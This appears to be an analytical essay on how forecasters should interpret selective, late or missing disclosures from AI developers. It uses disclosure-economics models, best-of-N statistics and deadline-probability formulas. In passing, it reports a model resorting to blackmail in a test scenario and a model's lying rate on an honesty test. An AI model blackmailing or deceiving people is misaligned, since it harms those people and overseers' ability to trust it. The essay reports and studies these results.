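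When the target is the whole industry's progress, adding the companies together is often simpler than pooling them, because customers who switch between companies don't affect the total. Anthropic and OpenAI together recorded revenue of about $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, a pace of 4.8x a year. Todd had measured growth among the leading developers at 4.7x in 2025 and 8x, annualised, in early 2026. His group of companies was somewhat different, but on these figures the acceleration he saw in the spring had ended by the autumn.

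## Reading a selective report

The Kalman filter treats each surprise as random measurement error, as likely to be positive as negative. That assumption fails when a developer looks at a figure before deciding whether to publish it. Forecasters then have to interpret the missing figures as well as the published ones.

### Why silence should give a developer away

In 1981 two economists argued that a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers conclude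 the box is empty.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that knows its own pace of progress. Put the pace on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose the developer wants readers' estimate to be as high as possible. If readers expect developers to publish only values above 0.8, they will estimate a silent developer's pace at 0.4, the average of everything below 0.8. Any developer above 0.4 then does better by publishing. Once readers expect that, they lower their estimate for a silent developer to 0.2, so developers above 0.2 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

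Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But averaged over all the data he might have had, the buyer's estimates must equal the prior, whether he reveals everything or not. Since the buyer's estimate is never lower than it would be with the full data, and has the same average, the two must always be equal.

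The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Readers know that the developer has the figure.
- The developer's statements are true, and readers can confirm it. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Readers know whether the developer wants a higher or a lower estimate.
- Readers notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion.

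Reports from AI developers break all of these to some degree. For the moment, assume that whatever a developer publishes is true.

### When readers don't know what the developer knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out one answer, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988. Some managers may have no news and no way to prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one of them.

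Suppose that the developer has the figure with probability 0.7, and that it publishes only values above some threshold T. Silence can then come about in two ways. Either the developer has no figure (probability 0.3, average value 0.5) or it has one below T (probability 0.7 × T, average value T/2). Readers who hear nothing should therefore estimate:

average after silence = (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × T × T/2) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × T)

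At the threshold, the developer must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If silence gave readers a higher estimate than T, a developer at T would stay silent, and if it gave a lower one, developers just below T would publish. The average after silence must therefore equal T:

0.3T + 0.7T² = 0.15 + 0.35T²

0.35T² + 0.3T − 0.15 = 0

The positive solution is T = 0.354. A developer would therefore publish a value of 0.4 but withhold 0.3. A reader who sees no figure should lower their estimate from 0.5 to 0.354. If p is the probability that the developer has no figure, the threshold in this example is √p ÷ (1 + √p), which is 0.09 when p is 1% and 0.41 when p is 50%.

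In the 0.7 case, the developer is silent 55% of the time, and 55% of those silences are innocent. The published values average 0.68, so a forecaster who ignores the silences will overestimate the typical pace, which is 0.5.

The probability p that a developer doesn't have a figure depends on the kind of figure. Every company knows its own revenue, so p is close to zero, and a private developer that won't state its revenue must have a reason other than not knowing it. Uplift is harder to measure, and many developers may never have tried, so p is higher. Once a developer has published an uplift figure, readers know it can produce another, so leaving one out of the next edition should count for more than never having published one.

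Smith also shows that if the possible values follow a bell curve, the probability of publication doesn't depend on their mean or spread. So companies that everyone expects to do well should publish no more often than others. If the probability of having a figure is again 0.7, silence should lower the estimate by about 0.48 standard deviations. A forecaster who expects a developer's capabilities index to rise by 14 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4, would lower that forecast to about 12 if the developer published no figure.

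### When publishing has a cost

Verrecchia's 1983 model explains silence without any doubt about what the company knows. Publishing costs an amount c, perhaps because competitors learn from it, so the company publishes only when the gain in readers' estimate exceeds c. At the threshold:

T − c = average of the values below T

On the 0-to-1 scale, the average below T is T/2, which gives T = 2c. If the cost of publishing, c, is 0.1, the developer publishes values above 0.2, and readers should estimate 0.1 when the developer publishes nothing. If c is 0.5 or more, the developer never publishes and its silence is uninformative.

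*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's, that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure because withholding it does the company more harm. Silence about a figure the developer can measure well, such as its number of chips, should therefore be worse news than silence about a rough estimate of uplift.

The two explanations can be combined. If the developer has the figure with probability 0.7 and publishing costs 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.354 to 0.46, but the average after silence rises only to 0.36. The average rises so little because, as Smith notes, the threshold that the developer settles on without costs is also the one that minimizes this average. Near the minimum, small changes in the threshold hardly affect the average. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.46 gives an average between 0.354 and about 0.37, so a forecaster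 who knows the motive doesn't need to know the threshold precisely.

Smith's discussion of competition suggests which figures could hurt an AI developer if published. Publishing good news that is bad for rivals, such as a cheap supply contract, may discourage them, but publishing news that is good for everyone in the market, such as strong demand, may attract competitors. A result showing that a new training method works would also help any rival able to copy it. OpenAI's release of its pretraining figures probably hurt the company in this way.

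### Wanting to look fast or slow

So far we have assumed that the developer wants readers to arrive at a high estimate. High figures attract investors, customers and staff, but they can also alarm regulators, encourage rivals to catch up or suggest that the company has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Readers may therefore not know whether the developer wants a high or a low estimate. *Voluntary disclosure under uncertainty about the reporting objective* (Einhorn, 2007) examines this problem for companies in general.

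Suppose readers think a developer is equally likely to want to look fast or slow, and that it still has the figure with probability 0.7. If readers estimate the value at 0.5 when the developer is silent, a developer that wants to look fast will publish values above 0.5 and withhold the rest. One that wants to look slow will do the opposite. Exactly one of the two motives would therefore lead the developer to withhold any given value. The probability of silence is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 at every value, so readers learn nothing about the value from silence.

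The table shows how the reading of silence changes with the probability that the developer wants to look fast.

| Probability that it wants to look fast | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.57 |
| 0% | 0.65 |

A forecaster who is only 75% sure that the developer wants to look fast should lower the estimate by less than half as much as one who is certain. Publication can also reveal the motive. In the equal case, only a developer that wants to look fast would publish a value of 0.8. If that motive lasts, the forecaster should use the first row to interpret the developer's next silence.

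A developer may also have both motives at once. Smith describes work by Wagenhofer (1990) on companies that another party is more likely to harm when their news is better. In some cases, such companies publish only moderate values. Suppose a developer always has the figure and wants to look fast, but a regulator would penalize it heavily for publishing anything above 0.8. It then publishes only values between 0.43 and 0.8. Silence lowers readers' average estimate from 0.5 to 0.43, but raises the probability of a value above 0.8 from 20% to 32%. A forecaster worried about very fast progress should therefore become more worried when this developer publishes nothing, even though the average has fallen.

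The 2026 reports contain signs of both motives. Anthropic was selling shares when it disclosed its October run rate. OpenAI had a less obvious reason to look fast when it released its pretraining figures. It was proposing a common limit, and the case for that limit is stronger if progress is rapid.

Other statements would suit a developer that wanted its progress to look slow. In April, Anthropic gave a far higher estimate than Redwood Research of how much more productive Anthropic's staff would have to become before overall progress doubled. This made the threshold in the company's safety policy look more distant. Its autumn figure for the acceleration, a lower bound, was also below METR's later estimate, and it called its automation estimates conservative.

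None of this proves a motive, because honest staff making cautious assumptions could have arrived at the same numbers. Forecasters also risk circular reasoning if they infer from a low figure that the company wants to look slow and then adjust the figure upward, because their evidence for the adjustment is the figure itself.

A document's intended readers are a safer guide to the motive. A prospectus is for investors, while a Risk Report is for people judging whether the company has followed its safety policy. This difference may help to explain why Anthropic declared in its November prospectus that its research threshold had been met, a day after writing that its newest model had probably not met it. The motive is still uncertain, because companies describe risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

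Some developers may mainly want readers to trust them. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that real managers forecast bad news more often than these models can explain. He suggests that the managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear being sued for staying quiet. OpenAI's publication of its agents' weak results in November would fit either explanation. The more likely a developer is to publish whatever it finds, the less its silence should change a forecast.

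### The best of many results

A developer that measures something several times can publish only the best result without stating anything false. The expected exaggeration depends on the number of attempts, N. If the scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, the probability that all N fall below a level z is the probability that one does, raised to the power N. One can calculate the average best score from this distribution.

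| Number of scores | Average of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Not all of this is illusion. If the scores belong to different versions of a model, the winner is probably a better version as well as a luckier one. The real part follows the same pattern as the gain in the Kalman filter:

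real part of the winner's lead = variance of true ability ÷ (variance of true ability + variance of error)

If the versions are identical, all of the lead is luck. If true differences and errors are equally large, half of it is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers used data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test several versions privately and choose which score to make public. Meta tested 27 versions in one month shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic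 laboratories.

To measure the advantage, they submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. The researchers give each score a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of each score is about 11 points, and two copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The highest-scoring of 10 identical copies would then score about 17 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22.

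Their simulation is harder to interpret because the paper gives two sizes for the effect. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Even the smaller gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than voting error alone would produce. If voting error were 11 points, about five-sixths of the winner's lead would then reflect a real difference between the versions. A forecaster interested in the best model a company can build would overestimate it by only about 8 points, provided that the company releases the version it tested, which Singh and colleagues found was not guaranteed.

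The part of a version's score that came from luck also shrinks if voting continues. Votes cast after the company has chosen the version don't share the errors that made it win, so once there are three times as many later votes as earlier ones, only a quarter of that part is left.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on, which may be the more lasting problem. When the researchers tested three versions instead of one, the share of users' prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of a model's training data that came from Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Gains of this kind are definition bias, because the score has really gone up but has become a worse measure of general ability.

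Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than its rivals' models. They disclose this, and the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of the organisers. They accept that companies have good reasons to test unreleased models privately, but want the organisers to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at a time, for example to three. By the table above, a limit of three would reduce the expected advantage from 2.00 standard deviations for 27 versions to 0.85.

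Forecasters should be especially careful with runs of new records. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could lead twice within a week unless it was testing several versions at once. A forecaster who counted these as three advances would have overestimated the pace of progress.

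### Choosing the test and the date

A developer can also test one model on many benchmarks and report only some of them. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a salesman faces a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no more favourable than the worst one reported.

Readers who know how many tests a developer ran can correct for selective reporting. Suppose a developer ran 20 equally relevant benchmarks and published the best 5. If the results are independent and follow a bell curve, those 5 will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the average of all 20. The other 15 results can be no higher than the lowest published one. If readers don't know whether the developer ran 5 benchmarks or 20, they can't tell whether it is withholding results or has no others to report,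 as in Dye's model. Milgrom mentions this possibility but doesn't pursue it.

A selective report is more useful if someone outside the company chose the tests, or if the company named them before it had results. OpenAI's version of the capabilities index doesn't fully meet either condition, though the company did acknowledge the direction of the bias.

Developers also choose when to disclose. *Not Only What But also When*, a theoretical paper on voluntary disclosure, predicts that managers tend to disclose early when they care more about the short-term share price, for example before issuing new shares or debt. Anthropic's statements are consistent with this. It announced a run rate alongside its funding round in September 2025, and disclosed the October 2026 figure nine days before its shares began trading. But investors ask for recent figures whenever a company raises money, so Anthropic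 could have published at those times even if the figures had been disappointing.

Selective reporting can bias revenue figures more when growth is slow. Suppose that each monthly figure has an independent error of 10%. If underlying revenue is flat, a company that publishes the best of three months will overstate it by about 9% on average. If revenue grows 10x a year, it rises by 21% a month, so the latest figure is usually the highest despite the error, and the company gains little by waiting for a lucky month. Quarterly accounts should help to reveal selective reporting because they include the months that a company leaves out.

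### How readers treat silence

Unravelling also requires sceptical readers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments that tested this. One participant chose whether to reveal private information, and another then acted with or without it. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed about each other.

The participants with information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. They withheld more when they expected the recipients to be lenient, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

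Forecasters of AI progress rarely get that kind of feedback, because a figure that a developer withholds usually stays hidden. They can therefore make the same mistake for years. Laboratory participants are not professional forecasters, but experience helps only people who later learn the withheld figures.

Credulous readers also give developers a reason to withhold more. Suppose the developer always has the figure and wants to look fast, but 30% of readers ignore silence and keep their estimate at 0.5. If the developer cares about the average of all readers' estimates, it will withhold every figure below 0.23, and unravelling stops there. When the developer stays silent, sceptical readers should estimate the figure at about 0.12.

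Credulous readers affect the correct estimate after silence less when the developer might not have the figure. With the earlier 0.7 probability that it does and the same 30% of credulous readers, the threshold rises from 0.354 to 0.40, but the correct estimate is still about 0.355. A forecaster can therefore use nearly the same estimate without knowing how many other readers are credulous.

### Putting selection into the likelihood

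To correct for selection, the forecaster includes the probability of publication in Bayes' rule. For a figure y and a hypothesis H:

P(y appears | H) = P(value is y | H) × P(publication | y, H)

P(silence | H) = sum over all y of P(value is y | H) × P(no publication | y, H)

The earlier forecast for the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads started from a 30% probability that progress is accelerating. Suppose Anthropic's next edition could leave that share out. The publication probabilities below are invented.

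| Share that Claude leads | Probability of publication if Anthropic wants to look fast | If it wants to look slow |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 25% to 35% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 35% to 45% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Above 45% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If Anthropic publishes a share above 45%, its motive for publishing doesn't affect the forecast. A company that wants to look fast publishes such a figure with probability 0.9 whether or not progress is accelerating, so the 0.9 cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The forecast rises to 66%, as it did without the correction for selection. Selection alone is therefore no reason to discount a figure, as long as everyone knew in advance which figure it would be.

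If Anthropic omits the share, the forecast depends heavily on the motive:

| Probability that Anthropic wants to look fast | P(silence) if accelerating | P(silence) if not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.175 | 0.400 | 16% |
| 75% | 0.250 | 0.355 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.325 | 0.310 | 31% |
| 25% | 0.400 | 0.265 | 39% |
| 0% | 0.475 | 0.220 | 48% |

Two forecasters who disagree only about the motive could therefore end up at 16% and 48%. A forecaster without good evidence about the motive should stay close to 30%.

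A developer's motive may also depend on whether its progress is accelerating, because a developer with accelerating progress has more to fear from regulators and from its own safety thresholds. Suppose that Anthropic wants to look fast with probability 0.4 if progress is accelerating and 0.8 if it is not. The publication probabilities then no longer cancel. A published share above 45% raises the forecast to only 57%, because a company with accelerating progress would have withheld that figure more often. If Anthropic does not publish the share, the forecast is about 29%.

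Cancellation also fails when the developer picks the best of several figures and readers don't know which it will be. Suppose that each of N independent measures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 if progress is accelerating and on 0 if it is not. The developer publishes the highest, and it is 2. The ordinary likelihood ratio for a score of 2 is about 4.5. To correct it, multiply by the ratio of the probabilities that the other N − 1 scores all fall below 2:

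corrected ratio = 4.5 × (0.841 ÷ 0.977)^(N − 1)

| Measures the developer chose from | Likelihood ratio | New forecast, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 66% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 10% |

With 20 measures, a best score of 2 is evidence against acceleration, because accelerating progress would probably have produced a higher one. If the measures are correlated, they count as fewer than 20 independent measures, so the correction for selecting the best score would be smaller.

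When N is unknown, the forecaster has to average the probability of the published score over the possible values of N under each hypothesis, and then apply Bayes' rule. Averaging the forecasts in the table gives the wrong answer. If the developer is equally likely to have had 1 measure or 10, the average of 66% and 33% is about 50%, but the correct forecast is 40%. The two differ because a published score of 2 is evidence that there were 10 measures, since the highest of 10 scores is more likely to be near 2 than a single score is.

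## Late, missing and discontinued reports

A forecaster can update before a report arrives, because a late report is itself evidence if bad news tends to take longer than good news. The calculation uses the probability of still waiting under each hypothesis:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(still waiting | news is bad) ÷ P(still waiting | news is good)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that a report will be bad, meaning that it contains a figure the developer would rather not publish. Suppose also that a good report has a 0.9 probability of being out by 10 days after the expected date, and a bad one has a 0.5 probability. If nothing has appeared by then, a delay this long is five times as likely for a bad report as for a good one (0.5 ÷ 0.1). The odds of a bad report therefore rise from 3:7 to 15:7, which is a probability of 68%.

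The size of the update depends mostly on the 0.1, the chance that a good report is still missing, and forecasters rarely know that number well. If it were 0.15, the probability would rise only to 59%. A report that appears within ten days is also evidence, so the forecaster should lower the 30% to 19% before reading it.

The signal weakens quickly as delays vary more for ordinary reasons, such as holidays or legal review. The table assumes that delays follow a bell curve and that bad reports take 3.8 days longer than good ones on average. Only the spread of the delays changes from row to row.

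| Standard deviation of delays | Good report still missing on day 10 | Bad report still missing on day 10 | Probability of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.10 | 0.50 | 68% |
| 6 days | 0.26 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 15 days | 0.40 | 0.50 | 35% |

The report may also never come. Suppose that in the first row there is a 20% chance that the developer has dropped the report, whether the news is good or bad. Silence on day 10 then raises the probability of bad news only to 48%. By day 20 the probability is back to 30%, because almost any report that was coming would have arrived, and the developer was as likely to drop a good report as a bad one. If developers drop bad reports more often, say 40% of the time against 10% for good ones, a long silence leaves the probability at 63%. So after a few weeks the forecaster should think more about why a developer would abandon the report than about why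 it is slow.

### Late company accounts

Givoly and Palmon (1982), in *Timeliness of Annual Earnings Announcements*, studied 210 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 1960 to 1974 and found that they tended to delay bad news. Share prices reacted more strongly to early announcements than to late ones, presumably because investors had already learned or guessed some of what the late reports contained.

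A better test compares the actual report date with one that the company itself had given. *The Information in Management's Expected Earnings Report Date: A Day Late, a Penny Short* (Bagnoli, Kross and Watts, 2002) did this and found that each day of delay was associated with earnings about one cent per share lower. *Time Will Tell* (Johnson and So, 2018) looked at changes to announcement dates that companies had already scheduled. Companies that moved the date earlier tended to have good news and those that moved it later tended to have bad news, so investors could learn something before either the original or the new date.

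These results probably apply to AI developers too, but less strongly. Listed companies have a legal deadline and a long record of earlier reporting dates, so a week's delay stands out. CSET calls the information on automated AI research patchy, and nobody can calculate a normal delay from patchy releases. Bad news is also easier to define for listed companies, because shareholders want higher earnings, whereas an AI developer may dread reporting fast progress as much as slow progress. If the developer had not stated a publication date, a likelihood ratio much above 1.5 for a delay would need some special reason.

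### When developers choose the moment

Companies can also delay reports strategically. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a company that may or may not have private news while investors wait for outside news about the whole market. As in Dye's model, investors can't tell a company with nothing to report from one that is hiding something. Bad market news lowers their estimate for every silent company, so a company whose figure was too weak to publish before the news may now gain by publishing it. Good market news raises that estimate and slows disclosure. The model therefore predicts clusters of announcements after bad news, but only if companies could have published before the outside news arrived.

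On the earlier 0-to-1 scale, a developer with a figure of 0.3 stays silent while readers estimate the figure for silent developers at 0.354. If an outside study leads readers to lower that estimate to 0.25, the developer publishes. Several developers may publish in the same week for this reason, so a forecaster should not treat their decisions as independent signs of openness.

METR's estimate of 5 November was outside news of this kind, but whether it was good or bad depends on the developer's motive. For developers that want to look slow, a high estimate is bad news and a reason to publish something more modest. OpenAI's report followed 13 days later and included weak results, which loosely fits that motive, but OpenAI may equally well have chosen the date months before.

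*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn two pieces of information at different times and can publish either, both or neither. In equilibrium, investors read the same disclosure more favourably when it comes later, even though the information's value is unrelated to when the manager learns it.

The reason is the figure that is still missing. Suppose a developer may have two figures but publishes only the first. It had the second by spring with probability 0.4 and got it between spring and autumn with probability 0.3. If it published the first in spring, readers in autumn estimate the second at 0.354, as in the earlier example.

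Now suppose the developer published nothing in spring and the first figure in autumn. If it had held a second figure above, say, 0.2 in spring, it would have published that figure then. Readers can therefore rule out that it has been hiding a figure between 0.2 and 0.354 since spring. Those values are below the readers' estimate, so ruling them out raises the estimate to about 0.364.

This is consistent with the evidence from company accounts, which shows that late figures are worse on average, because the model compares the same figure published at two dates. A forecaster who has read a late report should let its contents replace most of the suspicion that built up during the wait. In the first row of the table above, even an unread report that arrives on day 10 is less suspicious than one still missing that night, with a 49% probability of bad news rather than 68%.

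### Late documents from AI developers

AI developers usually publish a system card, or model card, when they release a model. In 2025 several came late.

| Document | Model released or document promised | Published | Delay | Notable contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system card for deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | OpenAI's first "medium" risk rating for cybersecurity |
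| Google, model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short version in mid-April, fuller one on 28 April | About 3 and 5 weeks | Fuller version: no critical capability level reached, but an early-warning threshold passed in cybersecurity |
| xAI, final safety framework | 10 May | 20 August | 102 days | Numerical limits for releasing a model |
| xAI, model card for Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | Virology score far above human experts' |

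All three late cards contained something that a developer might have preferred not to discuss at launch, but so do cards published on time. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4's system card on the day it released the model, 22 May 2025, and the card described the model resorting to blackmail in a test scenario. Four late documents can't show that bad news caused the delays without a matching set of punctual ones for comparison. Google and OpenAI also had a more ordinary explanation, because both had first released their products in a limited or experimental form and published the documents as access widened.

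xAI's framework is the clearest missed deadline. In February 2025 the company published a draft that covered only future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The final version allowed xAI to release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The Grok 4 card, published on the same day, gave a rate of 43%. Readers can't tell whether xAI chose the limit before or after it saw the result. If it had kept to 10 May, the limit would have been public two months before the model was. The delay therefore did more damage to the evidence than 102 days of waiting would suggest, since a limit set in advance is a test and one published alongside the score may only be a description.

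Sometimes a developer doesn't plan to publish a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it didn't plan to publish one because the model was not at the frontier. After such a statement, the report's continued absence is equally likely under every hypothesis, so it gives forecasters no reason to update.

### Promises still open at the end of November 2026

By the end of November, Anthropic had apparently not published a second set of its pace metrics or the analysis that McCandlish promised on 5 November.

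| Promise | Made | State on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Further pace metrics, "regularly" | 17 September | No second set apparent after 74 days |
| Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, "in the coming weeks" | 5 November | Not apparent after 25 days |
| More on trends in acceleration, "soon" | 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2 | Probably the same analysis |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | 12 September | Under way |

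For the pace metrics, the absence of a second set of figures is mostly evidence about how often they are published. Suppose a forecaster in September thought a monthly cycle 20% likely, a quarterly one 50%, and a longer one 30%. The probability of seeing no second set after 74 days would be 0.1 under a monthly cycle, 0.85 under a quarterly one and 0.98 under a longer one. The monthly cycle therefore falls to about 3%, while the quarterly one rises to about 58% and the longer one to about 40%. A quarterly report would not be late until after about 17 December, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing yet about what the next figures will be.

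McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat also promised new steps on safety and security. At least some of what he promised has appeared elsewhere. The amended prospectus declared the safety policy's research threshold met on 10 November, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, set out voluntary safety measures on 30 November. The analysis itself is still outstanding, including which future models the company expects to speed up its research, by how much and when.

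Twenty-five days is not long for "the coming weeks", and US securities rules could be an innocent reason for the wait. They limit what a company can say about itself around a share sale, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for only 11 days. The essay shows that the company was willing to publish on related subjects in that period, which weakens this explanation a little. If a forecaster started with a 30% chance that the analysis is awkward for the company, and thought an awkward analysis would still be missing with probability 0.55 and a comfortable one with probability 0.4, the 30% would become 37%.

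A related figure may also appear in another document. thezvi traces estimates of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to METR's estimate of about 1.9, which adds data from more recent internal models. Forecasters who watched only for a report titled "analysis" would have missed the first estimate.

A developer can also keep a promise on time but in a reduced form. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that developers are not giving these evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because of the intellectual property involved. A record that marks promises only as kept or broken would not show this kind of reduction.

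### Delay, omission, replacement and ending

After a delay, the forecaster keeps the same model of the developer, carries the old estimate forward as usual and adds a modest correction from the waiting-time formula. But outsiders can measure a delay only if they have seen the original date. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the November date. The post adds that the prospectus filed on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. If that was the same delay, a forecaster who lowered an estimate of Anthropic's pace on both dates counted it twice.

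When a report arrives with one figure missing, the update should begin with that figure. It helps to have a list of what the previous edition contained. Anthropic's September figures covered its agents as well as the automation index and the shares of computing power. The Indian Express lists about 30,000 agents working on the main internal platform at any one time and more than a billion decisions on agents' actions in August, about one in 47,000 of which blocked the action.

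Suppose the next edition leaves out the share of computing power that goes to safety. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the share has fallen, and that Anthropic would be 30% likely to omit the figure if it had fallen and 10% likely if it hadn't. The omission should raise the forecaster's probability of a fall from 40% to 67%. It should hardly change an estimate of how fast capabilities are advancing, because the share has little to do with that pace. The omission could also be innocent, since Anthropic measured the share in one sample week and may find the exercise laborious. Omitting the count of blocked actions would be harder to excuse, because its systems presumably record those automatically.

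Omissions can be as small as a sentence. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus. The 2 November version added an admission that the company had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The 10 November version kept this admission but dropped the line "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." The new determination in the same paragraph largely explains the omission. Without that determination, the line's removal would have been the strongest evidence in the filing, and only a reader with the earlier version would have noticed it.

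Developers sometimes announce what they have left out. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That reason would apply most to methods that work, so the redactions don't suggest that the hidden evidence was weak.

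Sometimes a developer replaces an old figure with a new one. In November, for example, OpenAI reported a capabilities index instead of the number of experiments per active experimenter, which it had reported in September. OpenAI had a good reason to prefer the index, which is closer to the target quantity. But the company presumably still counts experiments and could easily have printed both numbers. A forecaster should slightly raise the probability that the count has fallen since September, then use the new index with a wide allowance for the change of definition.

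A developer can replace a measure but keep its name. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capabilities equally. If Anthropic split such computing power evenly between the two in a later edition, the reported safety share would rise even if the work itself had not changed.

When a developer discontinues a series, forecasters should update once on the likely reason and make less precise forecasts from then on. The reason can be hard to infer, since a company may stop reporting a number because it expects the number to disappoint or because the number no longer explains its business. There are examples from outside AI. Apple said on 1 November 2018 that it would stop reporting how many iPhones it sold, and two months later it cut its quarterly revenue forecast, largely because of weak iPhone sales in China. Netflix said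 in April 2024 that it would stop reporting subscriber numbers the next year, then added about 19 million subscribers in the last quarter of 2024, its largest quarterly gain.

An unannounced ending looks like a delay at first. The forecaster can assign a probability to each and shift it toward an ending as the wait grows, as in the example where the developer might have dropped the report. Once the ending is nearly certain, later missed editions give no further evidence about the developer. A forecaster who still lowers an estimate every quarter because the discontinued report hasn't appeared will end up far too low.

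New series are worth recording early for the same reason. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI called on other developers to publish their pretraining results as it had done. That they haven't done so yet means little, because none of them had promised to. Once one of them has published two editions, the absence of a third will be evidence.

### Questions with a deadline

Forecasters often put such matters as questions with a closing date: will Anthropic publish its analysis by 31 December? The probability should usually fall as time passes without the event, because fewer days remain in which it could happen. Let F(x) be the probability, judged at the start, that the event happens by day x. If it hasn't happened by day t, the probability that it happens by the deadline D is:

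P(by D | not by t) = [F(D) − F(t)] ÷ [1 − F(t)]

In the simplest case, the event is equally likely on every day that it hasn't yet happened. If P is the starting probability, N the total number of days and r the number remaining, the formula becomes:

probability now = 1 − (1 − P)^(r/N)

Suppose a forecaster on 5 November gave an 80% chance that Anthropic's analysis would appear by 31 December. If the analysis still hasn't appeared and the daily chance of publication is constant, the forecast should fall to 59% by 30 November and 18% by 24 December. Keeping it at 80% until the last week assumes that the daily chance is rising, which may be true but needs a reason.

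This predictable decline is consistent with the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. On the first day, the forecast has a 2.8% chance of rising to 100% because the analysis appears and a 97.2% chance of falling to 79.4% because it doesn't, so its expected value is still 80%.

The forecast should fall faster if the forecaster is unsure of the developer's intentions. Suppose the 80% was an average of two equally likely cases, one in which Anthropic is nearly ready (96% by the deadline) and one in which it is not (64%). The wait also makes the second case more likely, so by 30 November the forecast should be 54% instead of 59%.

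The forecast for a scheduled disclosure should fall mainly as its deadline approaches. Anthropic's next Risk Report would be due by 14 February 2027 if the six-month limit still applies, and it probably won't come early, since the last one came near the end of its permitted interval. A forecaster might give it a 90% chance of arriving by that date but only a 20% chance before 15 January. If it hasn't arrived by 15 January, the formula gives 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 88%. Assuming the same daily chance of arrival throughout the three months from mid-November would instead cut the forecast to 53%.

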